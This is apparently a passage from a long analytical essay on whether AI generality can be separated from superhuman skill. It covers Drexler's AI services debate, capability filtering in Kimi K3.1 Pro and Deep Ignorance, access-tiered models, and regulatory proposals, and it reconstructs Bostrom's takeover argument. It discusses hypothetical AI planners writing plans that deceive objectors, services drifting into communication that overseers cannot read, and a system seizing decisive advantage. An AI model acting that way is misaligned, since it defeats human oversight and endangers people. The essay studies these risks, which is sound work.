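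That reply may save Drexler's argument about safety, but it considerably weakens his argument about specialisation, because a planner of this kind would be general by most definitions, even if planning were its only job. He would then have separated generality from agency, but not from superhuman performance.

### The pull towards one system

Alexander compares AI services to machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body. Engineers did better by building a separate machine for each: the car, the crane and the gun. Thinking may be different because, as Ngo points out, people reuse most of their abilities from one task to the next. If many services needed the same abilities, building those abilities again for each one would be wasteful.

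Simple arithmetic shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose it costs $C$ to train a service from scratch, and there are $n$ tasks. Separate services cost $nC$ in total. Alternatively, a company can spend $F$ on one general model and then $c$ on adapting it to each task, for a total of $F + nc$. The general model is cheaper if

$$n > \frac{F}{C - c}$$

If a separate service for each task costs $10 million, a general model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each task costs $0.5 million, the general model is cheaper overall for 106 or more tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs $1.5 billion instead of $10 billion. This calculation compares the cost of reaching a given standard, whereas the dilution argument compares performance on a given budget. Specialised models can still be cheaper to run, because a small model that does one job uses less computing power each time. A company might therefore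 train one large model and then make smaller versions of it for particular tasks.

Some work may also be hard to divide among services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and update it. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a mind can have parts, but objects to parts whose roles people have to specify or understand, because developers usually get better results by letting the system work out its own internal organisation. He adds that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and dividing a system into services would no longer make it safe.

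Shah makes the same point about training "end to end", or adjusting a whole system at once to improve its final result. End-to-end training has replaced hand-designed stages in image recognition and much language processing. In emails that Shah published with Drexler's permission, Drexler replied that a system with broad abilities has no single end result. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning have little bearing on one another, so he expects few direct links between them. One reader suggested testing this by connecting two networks, one that plays a Mario video game and one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

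In response, Shah predicts that a structured system will perform better when data and computing power are scarce, and that a single trained system will do better on the tasks it was trained for when both are plentiful. Harder tasks need more of both, so he expects the hardest work AI can do at any time to rely on structured systems, while single systems take over what was hard a few years before. This pattern appeared in the informatics olympiad, where o3 overtook the more elaborate o1-ioi, but the system that beat the best human in 2026 again relied on a structured procedure.

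Drexler and Shah may also have overstated the choice between keeping services separate and training them together. Another reader pointed out that developers could do both. A language service could supply a translator and a spelling corrector, and learn from the mistakes of both. Shah agreed, but warned that the services would gradually develop a way of communicating that people could not read. The system would still look modular, but its developers would lose much of their ability to check what passes between the services.

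### When the collection acts like an agent

Somebody or something has to combine the services. Ngo thinks that an "overseer" able to do this for any new project would need superhuman planning, broad knowledge of the world and enough time to see long projects through. It would then closely resemble the general agent that Drexler hopes to avoid, with all the other services as its tools. Drexler could divide the overseer into smaller services as well, but the divided version might not be able to compete with a unified one. Ngo thinks it is hard to make powerful services safe individually and hard to combine weak ones into something competitive.

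Drexler has two main replies. One is that intensive training for a limited task removes whatever doesn't help with that task, so a well-optimised component will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The other is that a group of agents need not behave like one agent. Services can compete and criticise each other's proposals, so the collection may have no single goal.

Wei Dai asked Shah what would stop somebody from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah first answered that both would be limited, since the planner might think for only an hour and the other service would perform only the next step. Dai replied that an hour may be long enough to produce a terrible plan for curing cancer that includes deceiving anyone who might object. Shah conceded the point, but thought the danger would be easier to deal with because people could look for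 it in the plan. That helps only if people do look, and Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who would remove the human check and have the planner write directly for the service that carries out the plan.

Competition could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Ngo describes a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice about strategy. The company has no reason to keep paying her, so it lets the services make the decisions and gives them a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

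Drexler nevertheless expects such handovers to be rare. A missile defence system has to react faster than people can, but a strategy can take months to work out, and an AI that makes excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Leaders would lose little by making the final choice themselves, and he expects them to want to. The argument is reasonable for a head of state or the founder of a company. It is weaker for the smaller decisions that make up most of a company's work, where waiting for a person costs money and nobody's authority is at stake.

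Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others prevent it. He hopes that superhuman services for security and advice will exist by then and help to contain it. Dai doubted that there would be time, because someone could use the same services to help build the agent as soon as they were available.

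### The forecast after large language models

In 2019 Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole of human knowledge. A month later OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, whose successors went on to do much of this.

In a 2023 review of his forecast, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He said language models had significantly weakened this argument, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still considered his basic model of AI services sound, because companies were adapting general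 models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which he thought was easier than building specialised models from scratch.

Drexler's later writing goes further in this direction. In 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of his articles, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can steer through structured workflows. This is a sensible way to think about organising AI, but it makes the forecast of specialisation hard to test, because no system could be evidence against it if a generalist counts as a kind of specialist.

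Part of Drexler's original forecast has held up. General-purpose models often work alongside narrow ones, as when Claude ran specialist programs to design proteins. They can also improve or build such programs, which is an early form of the service of developing services. The networks of released models usually stay fixed while the models work, as Drexler described.

Drexler was less accurate about which systems would be broad. He expected developers to use a wide range of tools to make narrow products. NVIDIA did almost the reverse when it used specialist versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra to teach the general version, which was the product.

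Drexler also expected little practical demand for general agents, but companies now sell general-purpose models as agents that can plan and carry out long projects. These differ somewhat from the agents he argued against, which would transform themselves and pursue open-ended goals. A coding agent works on an assigned task and normally stops when the task is done. Even so, many customers evidently prefer to hand over a whole project rather than arrange a series of services themselves.

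Agents also work in teams, such as the group of AI mathematicians that Pharos organises. Team members divide the work and can check one another, as Drexler proposed. But he wanted the checkers to be diverse and independent, and agents that run on the same model may share its blind spots, much as the AI judges of NVIDIA's olympiad proofs did. Two copies of a model, one acting as author and the other as critic, are less independent than two systems with different training.

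The models in such teams are therefore specialised mostly by role. A face recogniser cannot design a drug because it never learned any chemistry, but a general-purpose model working as a translator may know plenty. Only its instructions, later training and tools keep it to translation, and its other abilities are still there if someone changes those.

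## Separating capabilities on purpose: filtered training and proposed laws

Some developers have tried to remove a dangerous skill from a general-purpose model while leaving the rest intact. Campaigners and legislators have proposed laws that would allow superhuman systems for particular jobs but forbid, or at least tightly control, those that can do nearly everything. Each plan depends on some capability being separable from others, though not always the same one.

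*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to keep users from accessing a dangerous capability. Developers can restrict access to it, for example by screening requests. They can train it out of a finished model. Or they can remove the relevant material from the training data so that the model never acquires it. Filtering the data tells us the most about separability because it shows how much of a skill a model picks up from the remaining data.

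### Hacking skill without hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model. The following month it published the weights, the trained network's numerical values, so anyone can download and run the model. Before the release, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

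The company then measured the effect with an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the score of the previous model, Kimi K3.

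| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, test version trained with the security data | 90.5% |

With the security data, the new model improved on K3 by 57.5 points. Without it, the improvement was still 48 points, or 83 per cent as much:

$$\frac{81.0 - 33}{90.5 - 33} = \frac{48}{57.5} \approx 0.83$$

This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in situations its developers didn't plan for, and write something precise enough to cause one. A model trained to repair software practises most of these skills.

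Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more of the later kind of training. It presumably retains whatever security knowledge K3 gained from its original training text, which filtering the later stages could not remove. The result therefore suggests that general training made the model much better at using security knowledge it already had, not that general programming skill can supply 83 per cent of hacking skill on its own. To measure how well a model would do without that knowledge, Moonshot would have had to filter the data from the beginning and train the whole model again.

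The 83 per cent figure also depends on how performance is measured. Filtering looks more effective when measured by failures, since the released model fails at 19 per cent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5 per cent. Allowing three attempts also compresses differences between high scores. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the three scores in the table would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 12, 43 and 54 per cent, and filtering would have removed 28 per cent of the improvement instead of 17. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much the choice of measure matters.

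The comparison also does not show how the filtering affected other skills, because it covers only exploits. The released model is clearly still good at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work at a command line, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The unfiltered version might have scored a little higher, or no higher.

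Outside tests confirm that a lot of hacking skill remains. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three simulated computer networks, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. The earlier K3 had been well behind the leading American models. In a test reported by the US standards agency NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. These tests used different networks and did not include the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, so they measure the released model's skill but not how much the filtering reduced it.

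### Filtering biology from the beginning

Unlike Moonshot, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the data before training. The study trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, it first removed text on "dual-use" biology, meaning knowledge that is useful both for medicine and for making biological weapons. A quick check passed most documents, and a more careful one examined the rest. The study then compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics, a harmless substitute for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

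The filtered models did badly on those questions but matched the unfiltered model on general tests. They still lacked the capability after 10,000 further steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas methods that suppress a capability in a finished model had usually failed after a few dozen steps.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) also targeted a harmless substitute, medicine. They removed individual words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents, and found that this took away as much medical skill but did less damage to the skills they wanted to keep. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as training with about 7,000 times less computing power would have. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, though all of their models were tiny by 2026 standards.

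These results look very different from Moonshot's, for several possible reasons. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model of that size may be able to work out some of what it never read. The tests also covered different skills. Somebody had to discover in a laboratory how a particular virus behaves, and a model that has never read about it will struggle to deduce it. In Moonshot's test, the model had the source code, which gave a sufficiently good programmer most of what was needed to solve the problem.

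If the last explanation is right, filtering will separate knowledge much better than it separates reasoning. *Deep Ignorance* provides some support for this. The filtered models had lost facts but could still use them when they appeared in a text the models were reading. As the researchers intended, the models kept their general ability to understand biology, which is part of what makes a dangerous text useful. To settle the matter, someone would need to filter security material from the start of training for a model as large as Kimi and test how well it hacks. Nobody has yet published that experiment.

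Developers can also use filtering to separate capabilities within a specialist system. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Both models are narrow compared with a language model, but their developers still thought they had capabilities to separate. A system that designs proteins can be dangerous even if it has no ability in law, chess or human psychology.

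### Fable and Mythos: one model, two kinds of access

Another way to separate capabilities is to release one underlying model in two versions, as Anthropic did in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

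Fable and Mythos therefore differ in what users can get the model to do, while the model itself has the skills in both cases. This arrangement only requires safeguards that can tell most dangerous requests from most harmless ones, which is easier than separating hacking from programming inside the network. The model also keeps all of its general ability, though the safeguards may inconvenience a Fable user whose innocent question resembles a dangerous one.

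Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, points out that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights cannot control how people use it. Moonshot, which published its model's weights, therefore could not have relied on restricted access. A developer that publishes weights has to remove a dangerous capability first or accept that everyone will have it.

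Even a company that controls access to its model might want to remove the capability, because it would then have less to guard. But people who defend computer systems need much the same skills as those who attack them. Moonshot argues that its model will help defenders, for example by checking old programs that rarely get a security review. A model without hacking skill would be less useful to them, which is a reason to keep the skill even if removing it were easy. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a training technique that could produce two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. The public would then get a model that actually lacked the skill, whereas Fable still has it.

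### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to separate much larger groups of capabilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the most serious danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, whose initials spell AGI. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to what other writers call performance. Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties, and he would allow them under varying degrees of supervision.

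Aguirre gives each property a threshold:

- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can carry out tasks of many steps or take complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or can easily be made to do so. Self-driving cars qualify and GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies and AlphaFold does not.
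- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3 qualify and GPT-4 does not.

The rules then depend on how many of the properties are strong.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
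| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval, based on evidence that the risk of major harm is low and on independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guarantee that the risk is limited, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Any system above a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer of a system strong in all three properties would also have to pay for any harm it caused, even without proof of carelessness, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre hopes the financial risk would lead companies to put off building full AGI until they could make it safe.

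The computing limits are $10^{27}$ operations for training a system and $10^{20}$ per second for running it, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, a fiftieth of the limit. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-4, or one five-millionth of the limit. A regulator who knows only how much computing power went into a system can therefore exempt most specialized systems and still cover the largest general models. This works only as long as broad systems take a lot of computing power to train, and Aguirre notes that in image recognition the computing power needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, $10^{27}$ operations in five years would achieve what nearly $10^{29}$ achieve today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

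### Whether Tool AI can stay narrow

Aguirre's plan works only if superhuman performance can be separated from generality in practice. AlphaFold and the chess engines show that this is possible for some valuable tasks. He argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without the rest, since physicists with good tools don't need an artificial physicist. The contest results are less favourable to his plan, because the best programming specialist, Ultra-CC, started as a general-purpose model and also learned from another such model's answers.

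Aguirre foresees and welcomes specialists of this kind. Given a fixed computing budget, he expects developers to spend perhaps half on broad training and half on a narrower range of tasks, which would produce superhuman skill in a few areas and nearly human ability elsewhere. Such a system probably would not count as narrow under his own definition, which requires developers to design and train it specifically for a fixed and limited set of tasks, so it would have to qualify as passive instead. His accounting rules also require a model trained on a larger model's output to include the larger model's computing power in its own total, so a small specialist that learned from a general model above the limit would itself be illegal.

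His examples also show how hard the line could be to draw. He counts MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, as strong in generality. But as with AlphaZero, the learning method was general and no single trained player was, so a court would have to decide whether "the system" meant the method or the player.

Aguirre would allow systems that are both general and superhuman as long as they are passive, so his plan also requires both properties to be separable from autonomy. He admits in a note that this may be difficult, since greatly increasing any one of the three tends to increase the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training systems that plan poorly, or that answer questions but avoid recommending actions. Since he wrote, companies have moved in the opposite direction and now sell general models as agents. These models would probably count as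 strong in autonomy and generality and, given their record in mathematics and programming, arguably in intelligence as well.

The plan could still work. Companies combine the three properties because customers pay for the combination, and the law would aim to change that. A drug company might build a narrow chemistry system if a general model came with unlimited liability. Separability in practice depends partly on costs, which a government can change. But a government can't make a narrow system good at a task that needs breadth. Aguirre's example is the self-driving car, which has a narrow job but needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it safely.

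Aguirre also recognises that narrow systems can be dangerous. He would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that draws a simpler line. It has not become law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, say that nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which they define in two ways:

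1. a system that shows, or can easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks
2. a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government

The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The United States would have to seek international agreements to the same effect.

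Cappelletti describes the banned systems as ones that exceed human cognitive ability, but the words "match or exceed" set a much lower standard. A system that only matched people in a broad range of domains would fall far short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and would be closer to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. The summary doesn't specify which people the system has to match. If it means typical adults, today's models have already passed that level in many subjects. If it means professionals, the ban's scope would depend largely on whether "a broad range" could consist of mathematics, programming and physics, where the best models excel, or would have to include freelance projects, where they still fail more often than not.

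The first definition excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold and Stockfish, however well they perform, so it requires only that a system can be superhuman without being general. The second definition does not mention breadth. A system that could overthrow a government would probably be fairly broad, because it would need several of the skills on Bostrom's list of superpowers, such as strategy and hacking. But a system specialized in one sufficiently destructive technology might also qualify.

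The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, which it treats as steps toward superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits, so the bill would punish developers today for what a later system might do. The sponsors might accept this description but deny that it counts against the bill, since they want to stop development before superintelligence exists. Bostrom's warning that a general AI might work only once its last missing component is in place gives them some support, because if the final step could be sudden, a law that applies only to the finished system would come too late.

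A ban on precursors, however, requires much stronger separability than a ban on superintelligence does. If a trait leads towards superintelligence and also makes a model useful for ordinary work, banning the trait means giving up the useful model too. The Kimi result shows how this can happen. Moonshot removed the security data, but most of the improvement in hacking still came with the programming skill that customers wanted.

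The same problem affects a narrower idea, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. According to Reason, Casar said in November that such a ban would be a priority in the next Congress. It would leave generality alone and target Bostrom's indirect route from AI research to all the other skills. Removing the ability from models would be very hard, because AI research is largely programming and mathematics. An Anthropic model that made 30 biology programs several times faster was doing work very similar to making an AI system faster. Restricting what companies do looks more practical. A regulator could forbid a laboratory to let models design their successors without removing the ability from any model, just as Anthropic limits the use of Mythos without changing the network. Enforcement would then be difficult, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading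 laboratories and somebody would have to decide how much help is too much.

### Superintelligence for medicine

At least one large company has adopted domain-limited superintelligence as an aim. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed systems directed at particular problems and mostly confined to a domain. He rejected the pursuit of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. In medicine, one of his main examples, he predicted expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, and strong planning and prediction in hospitals and clinics.

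His evidence was the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a system the company had described that June. Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or machine starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. The system's most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly. A group of practising doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the comparison favours the machine.

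The Orchestrator is narrow only in that it performs one kind of task. It is a procedure for running a general-purpose language model, which plays the parts of several doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and look for mistakes. Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's o3, and that version of the system still contains all of o3's other skills, including olympiad programming.

Whether that is enough depends on what Microsoft wants from the limit. If it wants a product that gives medical advice and does nothing else, a general model inside a restricted procedure will often be enough, and generality doesn't need to be separable from medical skill. If it wants a system that *could not* be superhuman at anything except medicine, it would need a different kind of training that keeps the medical knowledge and leaves out most of the rest. That is a far larger removal than any of the filtering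 experiments attempted. They took one subject out of a broad model and found that the model still worked, which doesn't show that medical skill would survive the loss of most other subjects.

Diagnosis may be a particularly hard case. A doctor has to understand what patients mean when they describe a pain, notice when they are leaving something out, and know enough about their work and home life to guess what made them ill, none of which AlphaFold has to do. So a specialized system may suit parts of medicine, but the full range of diagnosis that Suleyman has in mind may require much of the general knowledge his proposal was meant to avoid.

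## How far the superintelligence argument depends on the assumption

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an intelligence explosion could end in the extinction of human civilisation. The argument is easiest to follow if a machine becomes general and superhuman at the same time. Chess engines, protein models and language models suggest that this need not happen, but this only partly weakens Bostrom's argument because only some of its steps use the assumption.

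### The argument in six steps

Bostrom never sets out the whole argument in one place. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, by the critic James Fodor, both reconstruct it from several chapters. Together they suggest six steps:

1. AI reaches human level, so machines can do the intellectual work that people do.
2. AI improves AI, because designing AI systems is part of that work.
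3. Capability grows fast, because each improvement helps to produce the next.
4. One system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
5. Its goals need not be ours, because intelligence does not determine goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.
6. Most goals favour acquiring power, because money, computers and raw materials help with almost any aim. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

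Such a system would probably take control of the world's resources, and humanity might not survive. Bostrom concludes that this is a plausible default outcome, not that it will happen.

Three imaginary systems show where breadth matters. The *all-rounder* becomes broad and superhuman at the same time. The *researcher* is superhuman at AI research and poor at everything else. The *uneven generalist* can attempt almost any task but is far better than people at some and worse at others.

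| Step | All-rounder | Researcher | Uneven generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level | Holds | Fails, but the argument can do without it | Weakens: there is no single moment when it happens |
| AI improves AI | Holds | Holds | Holds if research is among its strengths |
| Capability grows fast | Plausible in every field | Plausible in AI research, uncertain elsewhere | Weakens: the skills it lacks may hold it back |
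| One system gains a decisive advantage | Plausible if its lead is large | Fails until it acquires other skills | Weakens: rivals may be strong where it is weak |
| Its goals need not be ours | Holds | Holds, if it has goals at all | Holds |
| Most goals favour acquiring power | Holds | Weakens: it may not understand what power would do for it | Holds, though its attempts may be clumsy |

The researcher can skip the first step because Bostrom allowed for a seed AI that is good only at programming and AI research. Doubts about the researcher and the uneven generalist mostly concern fast growth and decisive advantage.

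### What human level would mean for a machine

A machine that thought only as well as a person would already be superhuman in other ways. Bostrom lists several, including speed, storage, reliability, and the ability to copy itself and share memories between copies. In a note that MIRI quotes, he points out that light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

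Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was unimpressed by this in his review of the book. He wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slower system could eventually do the same things. MIRI replied that Bostrom was worried about exactly this ability to save time. Someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with all of today's knowledge and technology could conceivably become the most powerful person alive, and their only advantage would be having the results early.

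A much smaller speed-up would still matter. Suppose a company runs 5,000 copies of a human-level machine, each at 20 times human speed. In one year they do 100,000 years of work, as much as 10,000 experts do in ten years. That is close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, as long as the copies coordinate well and never have to wait for a laboratory result.

A general system that is only human-level may therefore not stay human-level for long, at least at work that consists of thinking. A superhuman specialist doesn't become general in the same way, because running a chess engine faster doesn't give it any knowledge of law. So the separation between generality and superhuman performance looks much more stable in a superhuman specialist than in a human-level generalist.

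One complication is that "human level" may already include speed. If a machine counts as human-level only when it does as much per hour as a person, there is no speed advantage left to add. Another is that real systems are uneven. MIRI acknowledges that a machine unlike us might be slower than people at some tasks, and a thousand copies of a poor negotiator would mostly negotiate poorly. Extra attempts help when somebody can tell which was best, as they did for Ultra-CC at the informatics olympiad.

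### Chalmers's version

Chalmers's version of the argument suits the researcher because it begins with a single skill, programming. AI systems that are good at programming build systems that are better at it, and various reasoning abilities improve along with it. The argument requires only that these other abilities correlate with programming, not that the first system has general intelligence or that all abilities fall on a single scale.

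But a correlation may not be enough, because it says nothing about how much the other skills improve. Suppose another skill $S$ depends on programming skill $P$ as follows:

$$S = P^{\beta}$$

If programming improves a hundredfold, the other skill improves a hundredfold when $\beta$ is 1, tenfold when it is 0.5, and only 1.6-fold when it is 0.1. The two skills are closely correlated in each case, because the other skill rises whenever programming does, but when $\beta$ is 0.1 the system becomes far better at programming while barely improving at the other skill.

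Chalmers's argument also requires that a system's other abilities rise when it sets out to improve its programming ability, or that it can use its programming ability to improve them. The correlation among language models may not be of this kind. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but their shared training data and designs could explain this.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor thinks Bostrom's argument fails because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the mental tasks people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor judges how likely four important outcomes would be under each sense.

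| Outcome | Most human mental tasks | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth to superintelligence | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change of goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

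He admits that these judgements are vague and subjective, but he objects that no column makes every outcome likely, so Bostrom has to switch between meanings.

The first row is about Bostrom's model of growth:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies that effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there is no single quantity to put into the equation. Better AI design might have to improve each ability separately, in the right balance with the others.

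One reader answered that an AI could improve several abilities at once. MIRI makes a related point with a story about a Sumerian merchant who sees the invention of writing and predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. No single number measures a society's knowledge, and the merchant could not have said which discoveries would come when, but the prediction was still useful.

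The charge of equivocation also has a more direct answer. Bostrom needs only one system that could have all the relevant abilities, perhaps at different times, not one meaning of intelligence that supports every outcome. Skill at AI research could drive the growth, and the system could then use it to develop social skills or strategic judgement. Somebody still has to show, however, that research skill can produce the other abilities.

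Fodor's worry about balance also applies within AI research, which is itself a mixture of tasks. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and the remaining 20 per cent no faster. The overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 80 per cent of research time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times faster. When a system's abilities are uneven, growth can depend more on the tasks it does badly than on those it does very well. In Drexler's picture, AI services take over research one task at a time, so the same bottleneck remains until they take over the last slow task.

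### MIRI's five questions

Davis also criticised the idea that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". MIRI replied that Bostrom's forecast of a fast or moderately fast explosion rests instead on five questions:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI probably come from systems that improve themselves?
2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from a skill, such as programming, that makes further gains in that same skill easier?
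3. Will those gains speed up, or will progress repeatedly stall?
4. If they speed up, will the other abilities that matter improve as well, or lag far behind?
5. How long will it take to get from the first self-reinforcing improvements to superintelligence?

A person could answer yes to the parts about self-improvement while picturing the researcher, a system with no breadth. Separability matters when MIRI asks whether other abilities will keep up. It also affects the timing, because the system becomes a superintelligence only when its slowest important skill becomes superhuman. An AI might go from good to extraordinary at programming in months but need years to become a good diplomat.

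### How quickly an AI could master other fields

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* approaches the same problem through research on human experts. Experts learn to recognise situations and know what to expect next by practising with feedback. Some professions offer much better feedback than others, so weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become reliably good at their work, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers tend not to. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an analyst may never learn whether an assessment was right.

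An AI could start with mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science because they need little contact with the outside world. It could use those skills to improve its own algorithms, so that it learned faster and from fewer examples. Sotala thinks it could then study many other fields from existing records. Chess players learn this way when they work through a grandmaster's published games, guessing each move and checking the answer. An AI could likewise practise on recorded conversations by predicting what each person will say next. Physics would be harder because it would probably need new experiments.

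Language models have since learned a lot about people from this kind of material. But predicting a conversation is easier than steering one. A transcript shows how a customer responded to the salesman's pitch, but not how she would have responded to a different one. Somebody who wants to persuade people has to know how they would respond to different pitches, and usually has to try those pitches to find out.

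Sotala also considers whether some fields are too unpredictable for anyone to master. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, so most people are evidently not close to the limit of what can be predicted. People's mental simulations also tend to cover only about three causes and six steps, which a machine could easily exceed. For some questions, such as distant political events, the limit may be low for everyone, but then an AI's ignorance is less of a handicap because its opponents are just as ignorant.

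Sotala concludes that an AI could not make a plan that anticipates everything, but might adapt to events faster than its opponents. He finds only that rapid growth in important real-world abilities cannot be ruled out. The evidence about feedback suggests that this growth would be uneven.

### Evidence from Anthropic

Until recently, claims that AI could speed up AI research were mostly theoretical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some of the first evidence from inside a leading laboratory. METR, an independent evaluator, spent more than eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen staff interviews.

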